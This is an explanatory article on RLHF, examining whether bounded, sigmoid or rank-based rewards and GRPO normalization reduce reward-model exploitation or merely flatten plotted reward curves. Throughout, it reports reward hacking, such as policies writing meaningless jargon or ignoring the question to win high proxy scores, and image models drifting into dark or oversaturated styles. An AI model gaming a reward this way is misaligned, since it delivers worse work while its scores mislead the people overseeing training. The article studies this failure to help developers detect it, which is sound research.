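# Does a Bounded or Relative Reward Reduce Reward Exploitation, or Only Flatten the Training Curve?

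## What is a transformed reward, and what is overoptimization?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to human judgment when nobody can write the desired behaviour down as a rule. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model to those comparisons. This *proxy reward model*, a learned and imperfect stand-in for the people, scores the output of the language model being trained, which is called the *policy*. A policy can get high scores through the reward model's mistakes as well as through good writing, so many developers transform the scores before using them in training. They cap them, squash them into a fixed range, or keep only their order. The number before this step is the *raw proxy score*, and the number the training algorithm receives is the *transformed reward*.

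Suppose a developer trains the same policy twice, once on raw proxy scores and once on a transformed reward, and plots the average reward at each step. The raw-score curve climbs to the end of the run, while the transformed-reward curve rises a little and then flattens. The first policy may be improving, or it may have found a fault in the reward model. The second may have stopped exploiting such faults, or its reward may only have reached the top of its scale. The curves don't show which policy writes better responses, and putting them in the same unit would not help much. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three training algorithms on a deliberately exploitable reward, and among its 2-billion-parameter models, the one whose reward rose most slowly showed by far the least exploitation.

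### Where the scores come from

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

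Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding ten to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, state more generally that a reward shifted by any amount that depends only on the prompt fits the preference data equally well. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 1 on another. This is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, recentered each of their reward models so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

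Under Bradley-Terry, the size of a score gap reflects how often people choose one response over another, not how much better that response is. If two responses beat a decent reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time, a reader would hardly tell them apart. Yet their raw scores differ by about 2.3 points, the same gap as between responses that beat the reference 50% and 91% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that a learned model is unlikely to distinguish two such near-certain winners reliably.

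The training data do little to fix this. Annotators sometimes record how strongly they prefer a response, but Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual practice is to keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the strength of preference when training Llama 2's reward model, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank with scale.

Measurements on real reward models support this. *InfAlign* (2024) took a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored 100 responses from the starting policy on each of ten prompts, and plotted scores against ranks. On most prompts the points were far from a straight line, and how far varied by prompt, so the same gap in score can cover many ranks on one prompt and few on another. Small gaps are also less reliable. Using 25 human ratings per example, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that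 model scores agree less well with people when the responses are of similar quality.

### How the scores move the policy

In policy-gradient training, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm nudges the policy's parameters to make some responses more likely and others less. The *advantage* A is the signed weight on each response, and the update follows the average of

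A × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that raises it. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. As Lambert explains, the advantage measures how good a response is relative to the average, and the main algorithms differ largely in how they estimate that average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a separate "critic" network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean:

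A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four responses in a group score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The update pushes the policy toward the fourth response and away from the first two. It doesn't push the policy toward the third, even though that response outscored half the group. *GRRM* (2026) concludes that GRPO depends on the reward model's ability to rank responses within a group, since a ranking error pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

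Now suppose the four scores are 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05. The advantages are exactly the same as before. Dividing by the standard deviation turns differences of a few hundredths, which may be noise, into a full-strength update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, a study of image generators, call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for much of the exploitation they observed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which describes GRPO as the mainstream choice for policy optimization, similarly objects that the formula treats reliable and unreliable scores alike. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that uses r_i minus the mean without the division. Under that rule, the advantages in the second group are a hundred times smaller than in the first.

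Developers usually add a brake. They keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the *reference policy*, and penalize the trained policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] over responses y that π writes.

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of scale. It involves no training, but draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the divergence was about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 samples and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

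With the penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, so a logged PPO reward may already include it. GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss, separate from the reward; *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. The penalty's standard purpose, according to *DeepSeekMath*, is to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model. *AgentMath* (2025), a system for mathematical reasoning, left the penalty out to give the policy more room to explore, following a GRPO variant called DAPO. Two runs with similar reward curves can therefore end up at very different distances from their starting policies.

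### Overoptimization and exploitation

Gao and colleagues use *overoptimization* to mean that optimizing too much against a learned model eventually hinders the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it more strictly, as a regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Here the term is slightly broader and means training past the point where a higher proxy score still brings higher true quality, so it includes a plateau. Human evaluation of true quality is expensive, so experiments often substitute a *gold reward*, the score of a separate and usually stronger reward model that the policy never trains on.

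*Exploitation*, by contrast, means gains in raw proxy score that come from the reward model's errors rather than from better responses. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from policies trained on raw scores. One policy, asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, produced a string of technical and celestial terms with almost no meaning. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, wrote at length about beaches and snorkelling but never compared the prices.

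A policy can exploit its reward model well before it overoptimizes. Gao and colleagues consider the simplest case, where the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is, on average, only one point above average on the gold reward. Half the gain in proxy score is exploitation, even though quality is still rising. In their experiments, gold reward rose and then fell, which this simple model cannot produce. They treat the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. The question about a bounded or relative reward is therefore how much of the score comes from error for a given improvement in the responses.

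Every realistic proxy reward is hackable. Under a definition from Skalse and colleagues, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* restates, a proxy is hackable if some policy earns a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. Aouad and colleagues note that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy avoids this only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Whether a particular training run reaches such a policy, and how soon, remains open.

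### The transforms

The table shows seven transforms applied to the group from above, with raw scores r of 1, 2, 3 and 6. In this example, the reference response scores 2, the running mean μ is 2, the running standard deviation s is 2, and the running range is −2 to 8. G is the group size, and the highest-scoring response in a group has rank 1.

| Transform | Formula | Result for 1, 2, 3, 6 |
|---|---|---|
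| Fixed ceiling | min(r, 5) | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Clipping at running statistics | r, held between μ − s and μ + s | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Min-max scaling | (r − min) / (max − min) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centered score | log σ(r − r_ref) | −1.31, −0.69, −0.31, −0.02 |
| Centered sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 0.98 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 2 − 4(rank − 1)/(G − 1) | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
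| Within-group win rate | share of the other G − 1 responses beaten | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |

The fixed ceiling is the crudest transformation. Fu and colleagues used it to test their principle that a reward should be bounded. They argue that very high scores no longer reflect quality and also make the critic in PPO hard to train. Clipping and min-max scaling are common ways to keep rewards within a range during training. Their limits come from the run's own statistics, so if the policy's scores drift upward, the clipping window does too.

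Wang and colleagues designed the log-sigmoid transform to give diminishing returns. Below the reference score it is close to a straight line, so poor responses still gain a lot from improvement. Above the reference it flattens toward zero. For the 99% and 99.9% responses described earlier, training on raw scores with a KL weight of 1 multiplies the odds of the 99.9% response against the 99% response by about ten, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. The reference should be the score of a good response that the policy can achieve. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the scores of responses sampled before reinforcement learning, and for harmlessness they used the score of a stock refusal. The transform is also meant for combining several reward models, so that a response must do well on all of them to get a high total.

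The centered sigmoid reward, which Fu and colleagues call Preference as Reward (PAR), is bounded above and below. It is steepest where the response and its reference score the same, which is roughly where training starts, and it levels off as the policy's responses score further above the reference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it equals the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the response to the reference. Fu and colleagues average it over several reference responses, ten by default.

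Ranking responses discards the size of the differences between their rewards. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that reward models learn which of two responses is better more reliably than how much better it is. They therefore replace the GRPO advantage with evenly spaced values from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. *Pref-GRPO* uses the within-group win rate for a similar reason, but as the reward, which GRPO then standardizes as usual. A separate model compares the images two at a time to produce the win rate. If an ordinary scoring model made the comparisons instead, and there were no ties, the win rate would hold the same information as the rank, and the rank advantage would equal 4 × win rate − 2.

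The choice of comparison matters more for reading a reward curve than the shape of the function does. The log-sigmoid and the centered sigmoid compare each response with a fixed reference. If every response in a group improves by one point, every transformed reward rises, though by less and less as the policy moves further ahead of the reference. Ranks, within-group win rates and the GRPO advantage compare a response only with others from the current policy, so they don't change if all the responses improve by one point. The fixed ceiling compares with a constant, while running clips and min-max scaling compare with the run's own past. Developers also combine these transforms. When Fu and colleagues trained with GRPO, they applied the centered sigmoid and then standardized the results within each group, so the raw reward, the sigmoid output and the standardized value could each be plotted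 as "the reward".

None of the score-based transforms adds information about quality. Each converts the raw proxy score into a new number without reversing the order of any two responses to the same prompt at the same training step. If the reward model scores an empty, jargon-filled response above a plain and useful one, the transform can narrow or erase the gap, but it cannot put the useful response ahead. A transform can therefore protect against overoptimization only by changing how strongly the policy learns from such mistakes.

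A flat curve then has two possible explanations. The transform may have changed what the policy learns: further points add so little reward that the policy stops accumulating them, and less of its gain comes from the reward model's errors. Or the transform may have changed only what the plot shows, while the raw proxy score keeps rising, the policy keeps drifting from its reference, and exploitation continues. Both can be partly true of the same run.

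## Why can the reward curve stay flat while the policy keeps changing?

For each point on a reward curve, the training code transforms the score of every response in a batch, then averages the results. The transform can give nearly the same number to very different raw scores, and averaging can cancel the differences that remain. When the reward comes from comparisons within a group, the differences can cancel exactly, so the height of the curve can be calculated before training starts.

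### Saturation and ceilings

Suppose the reference response to a prompt has a raw score of 2, and the policy's responses climb from 2 to 10 over a run. Three of the transforms would give these values:

| Raw score | Lead over the reference | Centered sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | Ceiling at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 5 |
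| 8 | 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | 5 |

The sigmoid rises by 0.38 over the first two points of lead. Between leads of 4 and 8 it rises by less than 0.02, which is under two millimetres on a chart ten centimetres tall. The log-sigmoid rises by about the same amount over that range. Saturation also weakens the training signal, but a weak signal can still change the policy.

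A few bad responses can offset a change this small. If all 100 responses in a batch score 4 points above the reference, the average sigmoid reward is 0.982. Suppose that later in the run, 98 responses score 8 points above the reference and the other two score 8 points below it. The average lead has almost doubled, to 7.7 points, but the plotted reward has fallen slightly, to 0.980.

The sigmoid reward can also stop tracking quality before it flattens. Fu and colleagues found that it initially rose with the win rate, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3, but the relationship weakened once the reward passed about 0.8. For a single response, 0.8 means a lead of only 1.4 points. A curve that climbs from 0.8 to 0.95 may therefore reflect little real improvement.

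An analyst who kept the individual sigmoid rewards could in principle recover the raw leads, because each lead gives a different sigmoid value. A hard ceiling destroys that information. With a ceiling of 5, responses that score 5, 9 and 40 all receive a reward of 5. As long as every response scores above 5, the reward curve stays flat however the policy changes.

Scaling rewards by the run's own statistics distorts the curve differently. One method that Fu and colleagues tested subtracts a running mean from each score and divides by a running standard deviation. Suppose the average raw score climbs by 0.01 per step, the running mean lags 100 steps behind, and the standard deviation stays at 2. The plotted reward is then a constant 0.5, even though the raw score keeps rising. Min-max scaling can even make the curve fall. If the running range is −2 to 8, a response that scores 6 receives 0.8.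 If a single outlier then widens the range to −2 to 18, the same response receives 0.4.

### Averages that move in opposite directions

Saturation is fairly easy to suspect because the curve is close to its upper limit. Averaging can also mislead when the curve is in the middle of its range.

If two responses each lead the reference by 1 point, their average sigmoid reward is 0.73. If one later trails the reference by 2 points and the other leads it by 8, their average lead triples to 3, but their average sigmoid reward falls to 0.56. The first response's reward drops by 0.61, while the second's rises by only 0.27.

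If the weaker response trails by 0.15 points instead of 2, the two effects cancel, and the average sigmoid reward stays at 0.73 while the average lead rises from 1 to 3.9. The reward curve can therefore stay flat well below its limit even when the policy has begun to produce extreme scores.

If the reward model is accurate, the sigmoid average estimates how often a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference, and the raw average measures how far the policy's response outscores the reference. But a developer looking for exploitation would want to read the responses with extreme scores, and the sigmoid average gives little sign of them.

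### Rewards with a constant average

Within-group win rates lose more information, because if there are no ties, the average reward in each group is always 1/2, however the policy changes. A group of G responses has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair produces exactly one win. Each response's reward is its number of wins divided by G − 1, so the G rewards add up to G/2.

The proof doesn't depend on the responses or the quality of the comparisons, so the average is one half whether the answers are all excellent or all nonsense, and even if the judge tosses a coin. Centered ranks also have a fixed average. In the rank advantage of Choi and colleagues, 2 − 4(rank − 1)/(G − 1), the average of rank − 1 is (G − 1)/2, so the average advantage is 2 − 2 = 0.

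Plotting the spread of the rewards would not help if an ordinary scoring model decides the wins. Without ties, every group of four receives 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 in some order, so the minimum, maximum and standard deviation are constant too. With a judge that compares responses directly, the spread can vary because the judge's preferences may be inconsistent. In a group of three, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each response receives one half.

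The average reward depends on how ties are scored. *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training agents on open-ended tasks, includes a round-robin reward that counts only strict wins, so neither response earns anything from a tie. If a tenth of the pairs tie, the average reward is 0.45. The reward curve can therefore move, but only because the tie rate changes. If each response in a tie receives half a win, the average stays at one half.

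Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a less obvious example in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long research reports, with eight responses per prompt. A language-model judge ran knockout tournaments within each group, and a response earned a point for every round it won. One tournament of two-way contests always awards 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. Min-max scaling within the group divides these by 3, so every group averages 7/24, or about 0.29.

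With two tournaments per group, the average depends on how closely their results match. If the results are the same, the average is still 0.29. If a different response wins the second tournament and the points spread out to 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average doubles to 0.58. The curve can rise because the judge has become less consistent, or because the responses have become harder to tell apart. The full reward also includes one point for following the required format, so part of any rise may come from better formatting. Yang and colleagues write that the tournament curve "cannot be used as a reliable convergence indicator". They use it only to check that the reward calculation is working.

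### How a constant reward still trains the policy

The policy can keep changing because each update depends on reward differences within a group, and these can persist while the average stays constant. Suppose a policy answers either plainly or in jargon, and the reward model always scores jargon higher. In a group with one response of each kind, the jargon response receives 1 and the plain response receives 0, so the update makes jargon more likely. Over many updates, the share of jargon responses could rise from 1% to 99%, but the average reward would be one half at every step if ties count as half a win.

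*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states this as a general result. It defines the group objective J as the expected average reward of a sampled group. If the rewards in a group always sum to the same constant, J is the same for every policy, so its gradient is zero. An algorithm that actually followed the gradient of J would not change the policy.

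GRPO does not follow that gradient. The true gradient weights each response by its own expected reward plus its effect on the rewards of the rest of the group. When the group's total reward is constant, any gain for one response is a loss for the others, so the two parts cancel. GRPO subtracts the group average, which reverses the sign of the second part and gives it a weight of 1/(G − 1). The two parts then add up to G/(G − 1) times the response's own expected reward, a factor of 2 for groups of two and about 1.14 for groups of eight. Gao, Shi and colleagues write that GRPO amplifies this term "although it cannot change J".

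The derivation leaves out standard-deviation normalization. When win rates come from a scoring model and no scores tie, every group has the same standard deviation, so normalization only rescales the step.

They also show that this part of the update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective. With the contradictory judge above, a policy that mostly writes A would learn to write C, which beats A. It could then move to B, which beats C, and later return to A. The policy would keep changing without getting better by any fixed standard, and the average reward would stay at one half.

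In real training runs, the policy can change substantially while the average reward stays constant. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues trained their report writer on within-group win rates from all 28 pairs in each group of eight. Apart from ties and the format point, the average reward could not rise. Yet the model's score on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks, rose from 32.1 before training to 46.3 after one pass through the data and 50.6 after two. The same 72-billion-parameter judge model supplied the training comparisons and the benchmark scores, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences, but the policy had certainly changed.

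Even with an ordinary reward, the average GRPO advantage is always zero, which can also flatten the loss curve. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents that learn a card game through self-play, reports that centering the advantages kept the policy loss within 0.09 of zero throughout training. The agent still won 66% of its games over the last tenth of training.

### Comparisons with a fixed reference

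The average of a relative reward isn't always constant. The centered sigmoid and the judged win rate both use a fixed opponent, so one response's score can rise without lowering another's. Both measures have an upper limit and can saturate, but they can rise as the policy improves before that happens.

A win rate can show whether a policy is improving only if the opponent stays fixed. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare their rank-trained policy with a policy trained by ordinary GRPO at the same training step. In one summarization experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the rank-trained policy won 58% of comparisons at both step 25 and step 200. Its lead held, but this doesn't show whether the two policies were improving, since the opponent was training too. The win rates in *Alpha-Kitten* need similar care, because a scheduler chose the opponents and some of them were older,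 weaker copies of the learner.

### What the raw proxy score restores

The simplest fix is to log the raw proxy score before the transform. When a scoring model supplies the reward, this takes almost no extra work, because the training code has already computed the score. It also helps to log the largest scores and the share of responses above any ceiling, since a raw average can hide a few extreme responses.

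Several papers already plot raw scores while training on something else, although they may label the axis simply "reward". Choi and colleagues train on ranks, whose average is zero, and plot the average raw score on training and validation prompts. Fu and colleagues plot the raw score on held-out prompts beside the judged win rate. When a line in Fu and colleagues' charts levels off under the centered sigmoid, the raw score itself has slowed, so the flattening does not come from plotting a compressed number. This matters for their proposal to use a reward plateau as a signal to stop training, because a plateau in the sigmoid output alone would be much weaker evidence.

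*Pref-GRPO*, a study of image generators, shows that a policy can change while its average reward stays constant. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues converted scores from UnifiedReward, an image reward model, into within-group win rates and trained on those. Ties aside, the average reward was one half throughout, but the average UnifiedReward score of the generated test images rose from 3.04 to 3.20. Training directly on the scores raised it only to 3.14.

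Some methods, including the main version of *Pref-GRPO* and the two-way contests in *Tournament-GRPO*, produce only comparisons, so there is no raw score to log. A developer can still have the judge compare new responses with a saved set from the reference policy. This gives a curve that can move, but it requires extra comparisons.

A raw score curve tracks the proxy reward model's scores, which can rise even if the responses don't improve. When Wang and colleagues trained directly on UnifiedReward scores, the scores rose steadily while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, another image reward model, the scores were still rising when image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the colours became heavily oversaturated.

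## Does a bounded or ranked reward push the policy less hard?

A reward curve plots an average, but the size of an update depends on how much rewards differ between responses to the same prompt. A bounded reward therefore pushes the policy less hard only if it shrinks those differences and the training algorithm leaves them small. Standard GRPO divides the differences by their standard deviation, which undoes most of the shrinkage. The gaps between ranked rewards never shrink, because the ranking formula fixes them in advance.

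### One group under five rules

Suppose four responses have raw scores 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference response's. Their sigmoid rewards are 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, a range of only 0.017. The table lists each response's advantage under five rules.

| Rule | Lead of 4 | Lead of 5 | Lead of 6 | Lead of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, minus the mean | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
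| Raw scores, normalized | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Sigmoid, minus the mean | −0.0110 | 0.0003 | 0.0045 | 0.0061 |
| Sigmoid, normalized | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | −2 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |

If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the sigmoid makes the update much smaller. Its slope is 0.25 where a response ties with the reference, but about 0.004 at a lead of 5.5 points, the middle of this group. The advantages are about 36 times smaller than they would be for an equally spaced group centered on the reference score. A saturating reward is meant to have this effect, so that the policy learns less from each extra point as its lead grows.

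Standard-deviation normalization divides the small sigmoid differences by 0.0067, which restores the advantages to about the size they have with raw scores. This holds even if the sigmoid saturates further. If all four leads grew by another 4 points, the gaps between the sigmoid rewards would shrink more than fiftyfold, but no normalized advantage would change by more than 0.01. The log-sigmoid behaves the same way because the two curves have nearly the same shape well above the reference.

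The sigmoid does change how the push is divided among the four responses. The best response gets about a third less credit than under raw scores, and the worst gets a 22% larger penalty. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model where the policy chooses among the responses in a group, one update shifts the log-odds between two responses by the step size times the difference in their advantages. In that model, the sigmoid separates the two best responses only a quarter as fast as raw scores do, but separates the two worst almost twice as fast. The policy therefore learns mainly to avoid the response scored 4, though it still learns to prefer the 7 to the 6.

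The benefit is clearer when one response has an extreme score. If the lead of 7 were instead 20, as could happen through a fault in the reward model, raw scores would give normalized advantages of −0.73, −0.57, −0.42 and 1.72, which push the policy away from all three ordinary responses. The sigmoid gives −1.62, 0.01, 0.63 and 0.98. The extreme response still has the largest advantage, but the policy is also pushed toward the best ordinary response, and raising the extreme score further would not increase its advantage.

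### When saturation survives normalization

Bounding the reward sometimes makes no difference to the policy update under standard GRPO. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language-model recommenders, points out that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the normalized advantages unchanged. Min-max scaling and scaling by a running mean and standard deviation both only shift and rescale the rewards at a given step. They can flatten the reward curve, but GRPO's normalization cancels them before the policy is updated.

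A hard ceiling, by contrast, can remove the differences between rewards entirely. If the leads in the example are capped at 5, the advantages become −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58, so the policy no longer learns to prefer the top response to the two below it. If they are capped at 4, all four rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the policy.

Implementations of GRPO also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as Fu and colleagues do. Depending on its value, this constant can let a saturated sigmoid weaken the update. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages in the example shrink by only 1.5%, but they would shrink by nearly half if the leads were 8 to 11 points, and by 98% if the leads were 12 to 15.

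Which responses are normalized together matters more. Fu and colleagues' version of PPO normalizes advantages across a batch instead of within each prompt's group. According to *Many Right Answers*, batch scaling weights each group in proportion to its share of the batch's reward variance, while group scaling weights every group equally. Suppose a batch contains the saturated group above and a second group with leads of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. After batch scaling, the sigmoid advantages have a standard deviation of 0.04 in the saturated group and 1.41 in the other, so training concentrates on the prompt where the policy has not yet pulled ahead. If every prompt saturated at once, batch scaling would also restore the push.

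### The illusory advantage

Normalization can also magnify trivial differences in the raw reward. *Pref-GRPO* calls this "illusory advantage" and attributes it to image reward models often giving similar images nearly identical scores. The paper treats the group's standard deviation, σ, as a constant when taking the gradient and concludes that the gradient's size is proportional to 1/σ.

The gaps in the numerator shrink together with σ, so a group with close scores gets an update of about the same size as a group with widely spread ones, when it should get a much smaller one. *Many Right Answers* shows that the squared advantages in a group of G responses add up to G − 1 for any nonzero spread. (This uses the sample standard deviation. With the population version, as in the table, they add up to G.) If seven of eight responses tie and the other scores higher, that one gets an advantage of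 2.47 and the rest get −0.35, however large or small its lead.

How much harm this does depends on what causes the small gaps. If they are random errors, different responses benefit each time, and the policy mostly moves in no consistent direction. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, shows that the noise in the normalized gradient has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the spread of the rewards halves while the noise in them stays the same, this limit quadruples. A consistent bias, however slight, leads to exploitation because it favors the same kind of response every time, so the updates add up. A reward model that scores darker images 0.01 points higher can pull the policy toward dark images as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

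The best direct evidence comes from a different kind of reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents on long tasks at which they seldom succeed, with small additional rewards along the way. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in their small rewards, and normalization turns those differences into a full-strength update. Runs with the division failed catastrophically, while otherwise identical runs without it were benign. According to the paper, a bound on the total reward "does not survive group z-scoring", another name for this normalization.

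*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits normalization with making training more stable, because it keeps prompts with widely spread rewards from dominating the update. This is an advantage when the scale of the reward model's scores varies from prompt to prompt, as it often does. But a small standard deviation could mean either that a prompt's scores are on a compressed scale or that its responses are equally good.

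The saturated sigmoid is not quite a case of illusory advantage in this sense. Its rewards span only 0.017, but the raw scores span three points, which under Bradley-Terry means that people would prefer the best response to the worst 95% of the time. The sigmoid shrinks the signal and the noise in the raw scores by roughly the same factor, so when normalization magnifies both again, the update is no noisier than before. The objection to normalization here is simply that the developer wanted the policy to stop optimizing for such differences.

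### Do ranks escape it?

With ranks, the top response gets an advantage of 2, however extreme its score. In normalized GRPO, a single outlier in a group of G responses can get an advantage as high as √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight responses and 7.9 for 64. But with five or fewer responses, √(G − 1) is at most 2, so ranks push the best response at least as hard as normalized GRPO can.

Ranking does not remove the illusory advantage, since scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05 get the same rank advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. In one respect it makes the problem worse, because it also spreads out near-ties within a group whose scores otherwise differ widely. With scores of 1, 3.00, 3.01 and 6, normalized GRPO gives the middle two responses advantages only 0.006 apart, while ranking puts them 1.33 apart, more than 200 times as far. For a group of two responses, the methods differ only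 by a factor of two, because normalization then keeps just the sign of the gap.

Choi and colleagues present this as a strength, saying that their method amplifies "small but reliable ordinal differences". Their argument holds only if the differences are reliable. Cui and colleagues show that if each score may be wrong by up to η, the order is certain to be preserved only when the smallest gap exceeds 2η. For the closely spaced scores above, errors of 0.006 are enough to swap two neighbours and move each one's rank advantage by 1.33. Reward models are also less reliable when responses are of similar quality, so the smallest gaps are the least trustworthy.

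Discarding the size of the gaps between scores may make responses worse even when the order is right. Cui and colleagues trained small models to imitate a stronger one, using a critic's scores as rewards. On held-out chat prompts, a language-model judge gave an average score of 46.69 to the version with rank-based rewards and 47.36 to a version that preserved the sizes of the gaps and exaggerated the larger ones. This is a single setup and doesn't measure exploitation, but it suggests that the sizes contain some useful information.

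Within-group win rates raise a similar problem if an ordinary scoring model decides the wins, because converting its scores to win rates magnifies tiny gaps between them. Four responses without ties always get normalized advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, in some order, however close their scores are. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, so dividing by their standard deviation no longer magnifies tiny gaps. But in this case the conversion has already magnified those gaps before the division.

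The better argument for *Pref-GRPO* is that its judge compares two images directly, so it may identify the better of two similar images when separate scores don't distinguish them. A pairwise judge can still produce illusory advantages. If it picks winners at random in a group of eight equally good images, some images will win more often by luck, and normalization will turn that luck into a full-strength update. Allowing ties would help, because a group in which every pair ties doesn't push the policy.

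### How ranks add noise to the gradient

Choi and colleagues also prove that their rank advantages make one part of the update larger. In simplified form, the gradient for one prompt is the average of A_i × X_i over the group, where A_i is a response's advantage and X_i is the direction that makes the response more likely. They hold the advantages fixed and look at the random variation of the X_i around their expected values. If these variations are uncorrelated between responses and have the same average squared size v, the expected squared size of the gradient's noise is

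(v / G) × (average of A_i² over the group).

Only the last factor depends on how the algorithm computes advantages. For normalized GRPO it is always 1. Rank advantages are G evenly spaced numbers from −2 to 2, and their average square is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)).

The factor is 36/21, or about 1.71, for groups of eight, so ranks add 71% to the squared noise. It is 4 for groups of two and about 2.22 for groups of four, and it approaches 4/3 as groups grow. The theorem covers only the noise, not whether ranks move the policy in a better or worse direction.

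The increase also comes from using ±2 as the end points. If the ranks of eight responses ran from −1.53 to 1.53 instead, their average square would be 1 and the extra noise would vanish. Choi and colleagues point out that ranks compare more favourably in very large groups, because their gradient has a fixed upper limit, while the limit they derive for normalized GRPO grows slowly with group size.

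Choi and colleagues connect the theorem to KL divergence. For a small step, the divergence between the policies before and after an update is roughly proportional to the squared size of the gradient. Larger gradients should therefore increase KL divergence faster, and the paper reports that it climbs steeply in rank-trained runs. The theory explains this only in part. It concerns the divergence between successive policies, whereas drift is usually measured from the reference policy, and noisy steps partly cancel over a run. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, which removes most of the effect of scaling the whole gradient by a constant. But ranks still change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. In groups of eight, they enlarge the reward's part of the gradient by about 31% and leave the penalty's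 part unchanged, so the same β restrains the policy less.

Ranks therefore push the policy at least as hard as GRPO does, and somewhat harder with the usual end points. If they reduce exploitation, they must do so by changing the direction of the push.

### Removing the division

The direct remedy is to leave out the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this variant in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* to address what they call a difficulty bias, not exploitation. In mathematics training, where a checker marks each answer 1 or 0, rewards have a small standard deviation on questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length that had encouraged long wrong answers.

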